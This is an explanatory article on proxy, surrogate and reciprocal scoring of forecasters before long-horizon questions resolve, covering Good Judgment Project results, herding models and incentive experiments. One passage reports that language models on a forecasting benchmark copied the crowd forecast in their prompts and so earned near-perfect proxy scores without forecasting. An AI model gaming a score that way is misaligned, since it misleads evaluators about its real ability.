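# Proxy scoring: rating forecasters before long-horizon questions resolve

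## How a forecast can be scored before the outcome is known

Proxy scoring rates probability forecasts before the outcomes are known. A forecaster gives a probability, say 70%, that an event will happen, and the scorer compares it with a proxy for the outcome, usually the combined forecast of a crowd. The closer the two numbers, the better the score. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues introduced the method in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) and proved the condition under which it rewards honest answers. It is an intersubjective measure, the term Atanasov and Himmelstein use in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) for measures of skill that compare people's forecasts with each other rather than with events.

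### Scoring against outcomes

The ordinary method is to score a forecast after resolution, the moment when the outcome becomes known. The usual measure is the quadratic score, or Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time.

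A score is of little use if forecasters can improve it by shading what they report. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports y. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = p(1 − p) + (y − p)².

Her report y doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (y − p)² is zero only when y equals p. She therefore minimizes her expected penalty only by reporting her true belief, which makes the rule strictly proper. Some reasonable-looking rules are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

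The same formula measures accuracy if p is the true probability rather than anyone's belief. All forecasters who answer a question share the term p(1 − p), which Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls "irreducible randomness". On average, their scores differ only by the squared error of their probabilities.

The best-known search for good forecasters by this method was the Good Judgment Project, a university team in tournaments sponsored from 2011 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first season, which ran from September 2011 to April 2012. It began with more than 2,200 volunteers, and 85 questions closed in time to count. The project then put its 60 top performers, roughly the best 2%, into elite teams and called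 them superforecasters. In the second year, their forecasts from a question's first week averaged a penalty of about 0.125 (after halving, since the tournament used a scale twice as large), against 0.23 for untrained people working alone. If they had merely been lucky, their scores would have been expected to slip back toward the average. They did not, though working together may also have helped. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the general method as scoring forecasters on more than 100 questions over about nine months, then selecting the top 2%.

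That many questions are needed because single outcomes are noisy. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions and found that a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was off by 15 only about three times in four. In a field of 300 contestants with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 points, the winner was most often someone around 100th in true accuracy. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while a few of the many slightly worse ones were repeatedly lucky in the direction of their errors. Aldous is cautious about applying this to real tournaments, because the simulation treats everyone's errors as independent, and people who read the same evidence probably err in the same direction.

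Forecasts about 2050 cannot yet be scored against the outcome. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of whether humanity will have travelled to Mars by 2030. Forecasters asked this in 2017 would have had to wait thirteen years to be paid and trust that someone would still be there to pay them. The delay can also be a problem for much shorter questions. The fifty state results in a US presidential election all arrive on the same night, too late to use them to decide which forecasters should get more weight in the combined forecast. An agency that wants to hire analysts for their judgment cannot hold the post open until enough questions have resolved.

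### Replacing the outcome with a proxy

Witkowski and colleagues keep the quadratic rule and change only the number that goes into it. If y is the forecast and T is the proxy, a number between 0 and 1, the penalty is (y − T)². (They write it as a reward, 1 minus this quantity, which gives the same ranking.)

To see what this rule encourages, take the position of a forecaster who does not yet know T but has some expectation of it, E[T]. Split the distance y − T into two parts, (y − E[T]) and (E[T] − T), and square the sum. The cross term averages to zero, because a quantity's deviations from its own mean cancel out. What remains is

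E[(y − T)²] = (y − E[T])² + Var(T).

The forecaster's report does not affect the proxy's variance, Var(T), so her best report is the proxy's expected value, E[T]. The quadratic proxy rule is therefore strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that E[T] equals the true probability, whatever that probability is. The proxy can be wrong on every question and still be unbiased, as long as its errors average to zero.

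The outcome is itself an unbiased proxy. It equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p), and substituting these into the equation gives the ordinary expected penalty. No quantity between 0 and 1 with mean p can have a larger variance, so the outcome is the noisiest unbiased proxy, and any other should make it easier to tell two forecasters apart.

Holzmann and Klar (2021), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, prove a general version of this and show how large the gain can be. In one simulation, they compared four models that forecast the daily volatility of a price, one of which had the same form as the process that generated the data. When they scored a thousand forecasts against each day's squared return, the correct model had no significant lead over any rival, with test statistics between 0.8 and 1.0. When they scored the same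 forecasts against the sum of squared five-minute returns, its lead was highly significant, with statistics between 3.5 and 4.0. There is good reason to expect the five-minute measure to be right on average, because it is a finer measurement of what the models were forecasting, but we don't have the same reason to expect this of a crowd's opinion about 2050.

The theorem also requires that the forecaster not know the proxy's value, T, when she answers. If she does, her best report is T itself, whatever she believes. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on open forecasting questions, many of them taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Until a market question resolved, the benchmark scored a model's forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the day before, which is a proxy score. In a later update, *How well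 can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that several models copied the market forecast when the prompt contained it. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. If the crowd forecast had barely moved since the prompt was written, a model that copied it would get a nearly perfect proxy score without making a forecast of its own.

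Karger and colleagues justified using the crowd forecast by arguing that it tends toward the truth as the resolution date approaches. This argument is reasonable for a question that closes next month but weak for one that closes decades from now.

### What the proxy removes and what it adds

Witkowski and colleagues consider an event with a true probability of 0.70 and two forecasts of it. Forecaster A says 0.79 and forecaster B says 0.60, so A is slightly closer. The table gives their penalties under each possible outcome and under two proxies.

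| Number that A and B are compared with | A's penalty | B's penalty | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the event happens) | 0.0441 | 0.1600 | A, by 0.1159 |
| 0 (it does not happen) | 0.6241 | 0.3600 | B, by 0.2641 |
| Proxy of 0.70 | 0.0081 | 0.0100 | A, by 0.0019 |
| Proxy of 0.69 | 0.0100 | 0.0081 | B, by 0.0019 |

Scored on the outcome, A has an expected advantage of 0.10² − 0.09², or 0.0019. Chance moves the difference on a single question by about 0.17 (one standard deviation), some ninety times as much. It would take around 8,400 independent questions like this one before A's expected lead was even as large as one standard deviation of the luck left in the average. (Closeness also depends on the rule. The logarithmic score, which is just as proper, puts B marginally ahead here.)

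A proxy of 0.70 ranks A first immediately and without any luck, while a proxy of 0.69 ranks B first. The ranking changes at 0.695, halfway between the two forecasts, so an error of just over half a percentage point in the proxy is enough to reverse it. If the proxy is 0.69 on every question of this kind, asking more questions only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

In general, a bias of b in the proxy changes A's expected lead by 2b(A − B), where A and B stand for the two forecasts. In the example that is 2 × (−0.01) × 0.19, or −0.0038, which turns a lead of 0.0019 into a deficit of the same size. Over many questions, the proxy's random scatter averages out, and so does a bias that points up on some questions and down on others with no relation to which forecaster is higher. A proxy also removes the luck of single outcomes, but it introduces an error that does not average out if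 one of the forecasters shares its bias. Someone who makes the same mistakes as the crowd gains on every question where the crowd is mistaken, and someone who avoids those mistakes loses.

The amount of error a group shares has to be measured, and it can be large. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) compares the rankings that various AI configurations gave in 100 scientific prediction tasks with the measured results. On a scale where higher means closer agreement, two configurations agreed with each other at 0.52 on an average task, while their mean score against the measurements was 0.33. They agreed more with one another than with the measurements on 81 of the 100 tasks. The consensus ranking scored 0.081 above the average submission, but it was still wrong in many of the same places.

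### Where the proxy comes from

The proxy therefore has to be right on average, and the mean of everyone's forecasts generally is not. Witkowski and colleagues show why with a biased coin. The coin comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Two forecasters each flip it once in private and then forecast a single public flip. A forecaster who saw heads puts an 80% chance on the coin favouring heads, so her forecast of heads on the public flip is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

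Suppose both report 0.68. Between them they have seen two heads, which makes the coin that favours heads sixteen times as likely as the other, so the right forecast is 13/17, or about 0.76. The mean and median of their forecasts are both 0.68. Each forecaster was cautious because she had seen only one flip, and averaging preserves that caution even though there were two flips.

This matters for honesty as well as accuracy. Suppose the forecaster who saw heads knows that her penalty will depend on the distance between her report and the other forecaster's. She expects the other report to be 0.68 with probability 0.68 and 0.32 otherwise, which averages 0.56, so her best answer is 0.56 even though she believes 0.68. If her penalty depended instead on the distance from a proxy that combined the information from both flips, she would expect that proxy to be about 0.76 with probability 0.68 and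 0.50 otherwise. That averages exactly 0.68, so her best answer would be what she believes.

The usual repair is extremizing, which moves the mean away from 50%. If m is the mean forecast, the extremized mean is

m^α / (m^α + (1 − m)^α),

which amounts to raising the odds to the power α. With α = 1 the mean stays as it is. With α = 2 a mean of 0.60 becomes 0.69 and a mean of 0.70 becomes 0.84. In the coin example the correct value of α is about 1.56. Had both forecasters watched the same flip, it would be 1, because there would be no separate information to combine. Witkowski and colleagues used α = 2, a value that had worked well on earlier seasons of the Good Judgment Project, and for the two coin-flippers this would overshoot to 0.82.

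Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give another reason that average forecasts are too moderate, unrelated to private information. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1. If the true probability is 0.95, a forecaster can be too high by at most 5 points but too low by as many as 95, so random error pulls the mean toward the middle. The median avoids this bias, which is one argument for using it, but as the coin example shows, it doesn't correct for information that people hold separately.

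One value of α may not suit every question, and it may not always be right to make the forecast more extreme. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that forecasts should be pushed away from the base rate, the general frequency of such events, rather than from 50%. The difference is large for rare events. Suppose something happens 5% of the time and forecasters with separate pieces of evidence arrive at a mean of 20%. Their evidence has moved them upward, so combining it should presumably move the forecast further up, yet the formula with α = 2 lowers it to about 6%. On several public data sets, the paper's method made the average forecast less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, raises the related worry that somebody has to choose α. The usual way is to check against past outcomes,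 but long-range questions have hardly any.

Opinions differ on how much bias remains after the mean is extremized. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) cites evidence that the extremized mean is close to unbiased. Witkowski and colleagues expect any proxy derived from the forecasts themselves to be slightly biased in practice, and their own test on tournament data suggests the same. They add that a forecaster would have to know the direction of the bias to exploit it, which they think is unlikely.

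Another option is to take the proxy from a panel of superforecasters, as reciprocal scoring does when it rewards people for predicting what a skilled group will say. The people being scored then don't influence the proxy, and the panel has a track record. But that record comes from short-horizon questions. Mellers and colleagues report that questions in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most. We can't tell from that record whether people who excel over such periods are also unbiased about 2050.

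*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2022) describes constructing an unbiased proxy from forecasters' reports alone, without distorting their incentives, as an open problem. The paper's method instead uses a biased proxy and corrects the score afterwards. It treats another forecaster's report as a noisy guess at the outcome, estimates how often such guesses are wrong in each direction, and adjusts the penalty so that on average it matches the one the true outcome would have given. The estimate requires knowing beforehand which answer is more common, and having many independent questions that look alike in advance, such as whether each of a year's studies in one journal will replicate. Questions about the middle of the century seldom come in such batches.

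## Whether proxy scores pick out accurate forecasters

Any real crowd forecast is probably biased to some degree, so we can't tell from the theorem how well proxy scores measure skill in practice. Researchers have tested this by scoring people against a crowd forecast, waiting for the questions to resolve, and checking whether the people with the best proxy scores were also the most accurate.

### Choosing the better of two forecasters

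Witkowski and colleagues used the third season of the Good Judgment Project, which began in August 2013. They kept only forecasts from each question's first week, which left 426 forecasters and 98 questions, and averaged each person's forecasts on each question. The extremized mean of these averages served as the proxy. For each of 210 pairs of forecasters with at least 60 questions in common, they drew 30 questions at random and used the outcomes to decide who had forecast better. They also drew a separate set of 1 to 30 questions and picked a winner on it twice, once from the outcomes and once from the proxy. They repeated the draws many times and counted how often each method's winner matched the winner on the first 30 questions.

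When both sets had 30 questions, the winners by outcomes matched 71% of the time. The winner by proxy score matched 65% of the time. These figures understate both methods, because 30 outcomes still involve a good deal of luck and the winner on the first set is sometimes the worse forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues correct for this as follows. Let c be the probability that 30 outcomes identify the better forecaster. Two such sets agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

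c² + (1 − c)² = 0.71,

which gives c ≈ 0.82. If the proxy score is right with probability s, it agrees with the outcomes when both are right or both are wrong:

sc + (1 − s)(1 − c) = 0.65.

With c = 0.82, this gives s ≈ 0.73, so the proxy score picked the better forecaster in an estimated 73% of cases, compared with 82% for outcome-based scores. Witkowski and colleagues point out that 73 is 89% of 82. That comparison is generous, since a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The proxy score beat chance by 23 percentage points and outcome-based scores beat it by 32, so the proxy achieved a little over 70% of the improvement that outcome-based scores did.

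The correction also treats every pair as equally hard to judge. If 30 outcomes always identified the better forecaster in half the pairs, but had only a 50% chance of doing so in the rest, two sets of 30 outcomes would agree 75% of the time. The formula would then give c = 0.85, though the real figure would be 0.75. Both percentages may therefore be somewhat too high, and I trust the comparison between them more than their levels.

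The evidence also comes from a fairly small group of very active people, since as few as 21 forecasters can make up 210 pairs.

With four questions or fewer, the proxy score picked out accurate forecasters slightly better than outcome-based scores did, presumably because luck in single outcomes then matters more than the proxy's bias. With five or more, outcome-based scores did better, and the proxy's success rate seemed to level off below theirs. A bias that does not average out over more questions would have this effect.

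When Witkowski and colleagues computed the proxy on the same 30 questions that they later used to judge accuracy, agreement rose from 65% to 71%, the same as for scores based on outcomes on 30 other questions. The 71% figure is the relevant one for somebody deciding whose forecasts to trust on the questions now open, but an employer who wants to know who will do well on future questions would need the 65% figure.

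### Correlations with accuracy on other questions

Atanasov and Himmelstein compared proxy scores with many other signs of skill. They studied 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project over four seasons. They split each person's questions at random into two halves and correlated measures from one half with accuracy on the other. They measured accuracy relative to other forecasters on the same question, so that nobody was penalized for choosing hard questions. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

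| Measure, taken from the other half of the questions or from a separate test | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy against outcomes | 0.74 |
| Proxy score, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Proxy score, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Size of a forecaster's updates (smaller is better) | 0.45 |
| Frequency of updates | 0.32 |
| Tests of fluid intelligence | 0.27 |
| Tests of political knowledge | 0.10 |
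| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Proxy scores predicted accuracy better than every other measure that needs no outcomes, but much less well than past accuracy did. Their correlation of 0.60 accounts for 36% of the variation in accuracy on the other questions, while past accuracy's correlation of 0.74 accounts for 55%. The figure for first forecasts is particularly useful because proxy scores for those forecasts are available soon after a question opens.

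Atanasov and Himmelstein had not tuned their crowd forecast for use as a proxy, so a better one might raise these numbers. They also fitted a statistical model that combined the measures available without outcomes. It gave the most weight to first-forecast proxy scores, followed by boldness, which is how far a person's first forecasts were from an even split between the possible answers. Among people equally close to the crowd, the bolder ones tended to be more accurate. They suggest that boldness might have added less if they had extremized the crowd forecast more.

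The correlation is lower when there are only a few questions. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023), 175 people forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health, five times each at three-week intervals. Proxy scores correlated 0.66 with accuracy on the same events. The researchers then split the events into groups of five and six, in all 462 possible ways, and compared proxy scores on one group with accuracy on the other. The average correlation fell to 0.44. With so few events, luck affects measured accuracy, which limits how well anything can correlate with it.

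They also tried an expected Brier score, which averages the penalties a forecast would get under each outcome, weighted by the crowd's probabilities. Its correlation on held-out events was 0.43, almost the same as the proxy score's. This is unsurprising because, on a yes-or-no question, the expected Brier score equals the proxy score plus a term that is the same for everyone who forecasts the question at the same time.

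### Accurate people who disagree with the crowd

In the same study, proxy scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the crowd is typically off by 10 percentage points. A poor forecaster who is typically off by 40 points, in directions unrelated to the crowd's errors, has an average proxy penalty of 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17. A perfect forecaster has a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01. The poor forecaster's penalty is clearly the largest, but the perfect forecaster still ranks below someone whose forecasts always match the crowd's, because that person's penalty is zero.

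This is a serious limitation if the aim is to find people who forecast better than the crowd. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore think these measures may be most useful for finding a small group whose combined forecast is about as good as a large crowd's, and that finding outstanding individuals may also require other measures.

The contribution score, which compares the crowd's accuracy with and without a given person, is one measure designed to value dissent. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine twenty equally skilled forecasters, nineteen of whom give the same answer. The twentieth may have information that nobody else has, and removing her could reduce the crowd's accuracy more than removing any of the others. But contribution scores can't replace proxy scores while the questions are open, because calculating them requires outcomes.

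### Asking people what others will say

A metaprediction might let dissenters show some of what they know. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance can also predict that the crowd will say 30%. If it does, her metaprediction gets a perfect score, whatever her own forecast. To predict the crowd well, she presumably has to know the common evidence and how people tend to read it. A good score therefore shows that she isn't disagreeing out of ignorance of the usual view, but not that she is right to disagree.

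In *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, Helmer, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked people for their own forecasts and then for two metapredictions, which are predictions of what the average forecaster and superforecasters would forecast. Participants could then revise their original answer and say which set of forecasts they thought was most accurate. People who made accurate metapredictions also tended to make accurate forecasts, and Helmer and colleagues call this link strong. People who correctly identified their own forecasts as the best of the set also tended to be more accurate.

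*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, a preprint, combines a simulation with a study of 894 people who gave both forecasts and metapredictions. In the simulation, a crowd forecast is, under certain conditions, a more reliable guide to the best possible forecast than a single outcome is. Such conditions are easy to imagine. If an event has a true probability of 70%, the outcome is typically 46 percentage points away from it (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3), so even a quite inaccurate crowd can come closer. If the true probability is 2%, the typical distance is only 14 points, so the crowd has to be much more accurate to come closer than the outcome.

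In the preprint's study of real forecasters, intersubjective measures captured ability more efficiently than scores based on outcomes. This seems to conflict with the Good Judgment results, where past accuracy was the better guide. The number of questions may explain much of the difference. Witkowski and colleagues also found that the proxy did better when there were very few questions, and Atanasov and Himmelstein's forecasters had answered more than a hundred questions on average, enough for much of the luck in the outcomes to cancel out.

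### Correcting for the proxy's errors

Surrogate scoring, the method of Liu and colleagues for correcting a biased proxy, starts with a provisional answer to each question, yes or no. The scorer draws it at random, with the probability of a yes set by other people's forecasts. Let e₀ be the chance that it is yes when the event does not happen, and e₁ the chance that it is no when the event does happen. Let S₁ and S₀ be the ordinary penalties for the forecast if the event happens and if it doesn't. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* gives the corrected score, which is

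[(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the provisional answer is yes, and

[(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if it is no.

A forecast of 80% has an ordinary penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. With e₀ = 0.2 and e₁ = 0.3, the corrected penalty is −0.32 after a provisional yes and 0.88 after a provisional no. If the event will happen, the provisional answer is yes 70% of the time, so the average corrected penalty is 0.7 × (−0.32) + 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.04, which equals the ordinary penalty. The same calculation for an event that won't happen gives 0.64.

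Surrogate scoring adds noise, so it needs many questions. In this example, its two possible penalties are 1.20 apart, twice the gap between the ordinary penalties.

The correction also needs good estimates of the two error rates, e₀ and e₁. To get them, Liu and colleagues take provisional answers from three different people and count, across all the questions, how often one person's answer is yes, how often two people's answers are both yes, and how often all three are. This gives three equations for three unknowns: the two error rates and how often the event happens. The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent once the outcome is fixed. If everyone has read the same misleading report, their answers will agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and the estimated error rates will generally be too low. The correction is therefore least reliable when the whole crowd shares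 a mistake, which is also when proxy scores are most wrong.

Atanasov and Himmelstein report that, across 14 past data sets, surrogate scores were slightly better than proxy scores at selecting top forecasters and correlated slightly more with accuracy on the same questions. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a live project that used surrogate scores to judge people's confidence in scientific claims and gave higher scorers more weight in the combined estimate. The project team could not say whether it had found the best experts because it had no outcomes to check against.

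### Giving some forecasters more weight

Even an imperfect measure of skill may improve a combined forecast. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* tests this on the same three data sources Liu and colleagues used: the Good Judgment Project, IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and MIT studies on topics such as state capitals, art prices and skin lesions. The method ranks people by a score that uses only other people's forecasts. For each question, it then averages the forecasts of the highest-ranked people who answered. The number of people included is 10% of all participants or ten, whichever is larger.

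The paper tries five such scores, including proxy and surrogate scores, and finds no significant difference between them in how much they help. The table shows the results for proxy scores, averaged over the data sets from each source and converted to the 0-to-1 scale. (The proxy here was a statistical model's estimate of the outcomes, which worked better than the extremized mean.)

| Source | Mean of everyone | Extremized mean of everyone | Mean of selected people | Extremized mean of selected people |
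|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4 sets) | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3 sets) | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| MIT studies (7 sets) | 0.205 | 0.263 | 0.172 | 0.211 |

Selecting people halved the average penalty in the Good Judgment data. But extremizing the whole crowd's forecasts did just as well there, and it did better in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In the MIT studies, where the majority was often wrong, extremizing made the forecasts worse, while selection still helped on average.

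Selecting forecasters by proxy score did not always help. On one of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition sets, the plain mean of everyone narrowly beat the mean of the selected people under all five scores. The same happened by a wider margin on one of the MIT sets, where the majority was right on only 62% of questions. There the selected people had a penalty of 0.268, which is worse than answering 50% on every question, while everyone together had a penalty of 0.237.

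The five scores also tended to rank the same people highly. Of the forecasters in the top 30% on each score, about half were in the top 30% on all five. Only about 60% of that common group were among the most accurate 30% of forecasters. That is twice the share expected by chance, but it means that a mediocre forecaster can do well on all five measures of agreement with others.

### Short questions and rewards for accuracy

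Most of this evidence comes from questions that were easy for the crowd. Half of the Good Judgment questions closed within 81 days, and the majority ended up right on 90% to 96% of the yes-or-no questions in that project's four data sets. People who agree with a crowd that is nearly always right will usually be right themselves. The MIT sets, where the majority was right 58% to 76% of the time, are a better guide to how proxy scores perform with a weaker crowd, though somebody already knew the answers to those questions or could look them up.

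Skill also seems less stable over time than a random split of questions suggests. Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of about 0.45 between forecasters' accuracy in one season and the next, compared with 0.74 when they randomly split questions from the same seasons. The 0.60 correlation for proxy scores also comes from a random split, so it may be lower for forecasts made a year later.

Finally, the Good Judgment Project rewarded accuracy. It publicly ranked forecasters by their scores against outcomes and chose its superforecasters from the top of the list. Nobody gained by guessing what others would say, so those whose forecasts were close to the crowd's had mostly got there by trying to be right.

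## What forecasters do when they are paid to match each other

A forecaster who knows that her reward on a question about the distant future depends on other people's forecasts may report what she expects them to say. Reciprocal scoring makes predicting those forecasts her official task. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting people with strong records, dividing them into separate teams, and paying each person more when her forecast is closer to the other team's median, as measured by squared distance.

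They designed the method for long-range forecasts and for questions that never resolve, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. Tetlock, one of its inventors, and colleagues later proposed using it to forecast human extinction and similar catastrophes, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). The idea is that a forecaster who thinks the other team is skilled and hard-working will expect its median to be close to the truth, so her best guess at the median is also her best guess at the truth. As with any proxy, this works only if she expects the median to be unbiased, which is harder to assume when the other team's members are also trying to match somebody.

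### Agreeing without doing the work

Karger and colleagues illustrate one danger of paying forecasters to match each other with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If Anna and Charlie answer 0, Bob must also answer 0 to win. All three answering 0 is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. The same is true if all three answer 100 million, or if all three answer 500 million. The prize is the same whichever answer they agree on, so if they would rather avoid the work, all three are best off agreeing on 0.

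One conscientious participant can remove the lazy equilibria. Suppose Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does, even if they don't know who. If the prize is worth the effort and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the modelling too. Karger and colleagues point out that this argument works for any number of forecasters.

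However, this depends on the prize being all-or-nothing. Anna can spoil a lazy agreement because the prize requires everyone to agree. Reciprocal scoring instead uses a team's median, which one careful person hardly moves. If eleven members of a team of twelve answer 0 and the twelfth answers 500 million, the median is still 0. The rule that Karger and colleagues recommend therefore gives a forecaster a reason to work hard only if the forecaster believes that most of the other team is working hard. The researchers suggest choosing people who care about their reputations, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions, and having outside judges assess the written explanations.

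### Why people leave out what only they know

A hard-working forecaster may still have a reason not to report her true belief, because using information the others are unlikely to find will move her forecast away from theirs. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, work out how strong this incentive is. They were interested in how markets react to central banks, but their model applies to any group whose members want to be both right and close to each other.

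Suppose the forecasters are estimating a quantity θ. Everyone sees the same shared signal, y, which might be a published projection. Each person also has a private signal, x, with an error unrelated to anyone else's. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a more reliable signal has a higher precision. Let the shared signal have precision a and each private signal precision b. With no other information about θ, a forecaster's best estimate is

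E[θ] = (ay + bx) / (a + b).

Now let a share r of her reward depend on matching the average report and the rest on being close to θ. With squared penalties, her best report is

(1 − r)E[θ] + rE[average report].

If everybody else puts weight k on their private signals and 1 − k on the shared one, their private errors cancel out in a large group and the average report is kθ + (1 − k)y. Substituting this into her best report gives a total weight on x of (1 − r + rk)b/(a + b). In equilibrium she uses the same weight as everyone else, so this must equal k, and solving for k gives

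k = b(1 − r) / (a + b(1 − r)).

The table shows the effect when both signals are equally precise. Errors are in units of the average squared error of a single signal, so they are not penalties on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Share of reward for matching (r) | Weight on private signal | Squared error of one forecaster | Squared error of a large group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
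| 0.9 | 1/11 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 0 | approaching 1 | approaching 1 |

Herding harms the group's forecast much more than it harms individual forecasts. When r rises from 0 to 0.5, a typical forecaster's error grows by 11%, but the error of the group's mean grows by 78%. As Morris and Shin explain, private errors cancel out in the mean but the error in the shared signal remains. Herding gives the shared signal more weight, which increases the error of the mean. An organiser who checked only individual accuracy could miss most of the harm.

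Karger and colleagues also analyse a model in which forecasters care about both the truth and a prize for matching, but in theirs forecasters still report honestly. Each forecaster puts effort into getting a private signal, which is more precise the harder she works, and then reports it unchanged. A larger prize only makes her work harder. Forecasters stay honest because the model contains no shared signal. With a = 0, the formula above gives a weight of 1 on private information for every r below 1. If a forecaster knows only that the others' signals are right on average, her best guess is that they will report what she believes.

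Real forecasters share much of their information, including news reports, published models and past trends. When the model includes a shared signal, a larger prize for matching also raises r, because the forecaster's own concern for the truth stays the same. The prize may encourage more effort, but it also gives forecasters more reason to ignore what they find. Morris and Shin add that when people use less private information, they have less reason to acquire it.

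Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, study rewards that depend entirely on agreement between two people. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which both report the answer implied by their common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that the other knows, and so on. For instance, someone labelling a photograph of a woodcock may type "bird" because the other person may not recognize the species.

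The earlier example of the biased coin shows how private information disappears. The forecaster who had seen heads believed 68%, but her best answer was 56% if the other forecaster was honest. If the other forecaster reasons the same way, her best answer falls to 52%, then to 51% after one more round. The process ends at 50%, the estimate they shared before flipping the coin. Waggoner and Chen prove that this reasoning always leads to the common-knowledge answer when people report an average and the penalty is squared distance.

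The result can be even worse if people must name the more likely answer instead of giving a probability. In an example from the same paper, recast here as a yes-or-no question, three situations are possible, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The correct answer is no in the first and yes in the other two. One player can tell only whether the first situation holds, and the other only whether the third does. In the third situation, both know the answer is yes. But the first player thinks the second situation is more likely, and the other player would honestly say no in that situation. The first player therefore always says no, and the other player's best reply is to do the same.

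Waggoner and Chen also prove that no payment rule can guarantee a strict equilibrium that reveals more than common knowledge unless it relies on an assumption about who knows what. The usefulness of a better rule therefore depends on whether its assumptions about the forecasters hold.

### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that soon resolved. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants answered ten questions about the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In one, the five most accurate people would each win $100. In another, the prizes would go to the five people closest to a panel of superforecasters. The control group could win the same prizes only by lottery. The table gives each group's median error on a scale where the control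 group's average error is 0 and lower is better. (The control group's median is below 0 because a few very poor forecasters raised the average.)

| Group | Error of central estimates | Error of full distributions | Median time spent, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy (Brier scoring) | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Control group | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
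| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On central estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring, and both did better than no incentive. On full distributions, which also included participants' estimates of how high or low each number might be, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03).

This is good evidence that people will work to match a panel they believe to be accurate, but weak evidence about herding. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2025), Lehmann points out that the participants were not trying to match each other, which makes the experiment closer to ordinary proxy scoring. They may also have thought that the superforecasters knew much more than they did. The panel competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, which gave it an incentive to be accurate that a panel forecasting 2100 would lack. Participants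 probably had little private information to hide, since the researchers gave everyone a link to the same historical data for each question.

The instructions told participants in the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Lehmann reviews experiments in which researchers said that honest answers would earn the most but did not explain the payment rule, and finds that this statement alone generally made answers more truthful. Some of the benefit in the reciprocal group may therefore have come from the instructions rather than the scoring.

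In their other study, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen proven forecasters in the summer of 2020. Each person estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next, and how those numbers would change under eleven policies and two combinations of policies. Their bonuses depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams could not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

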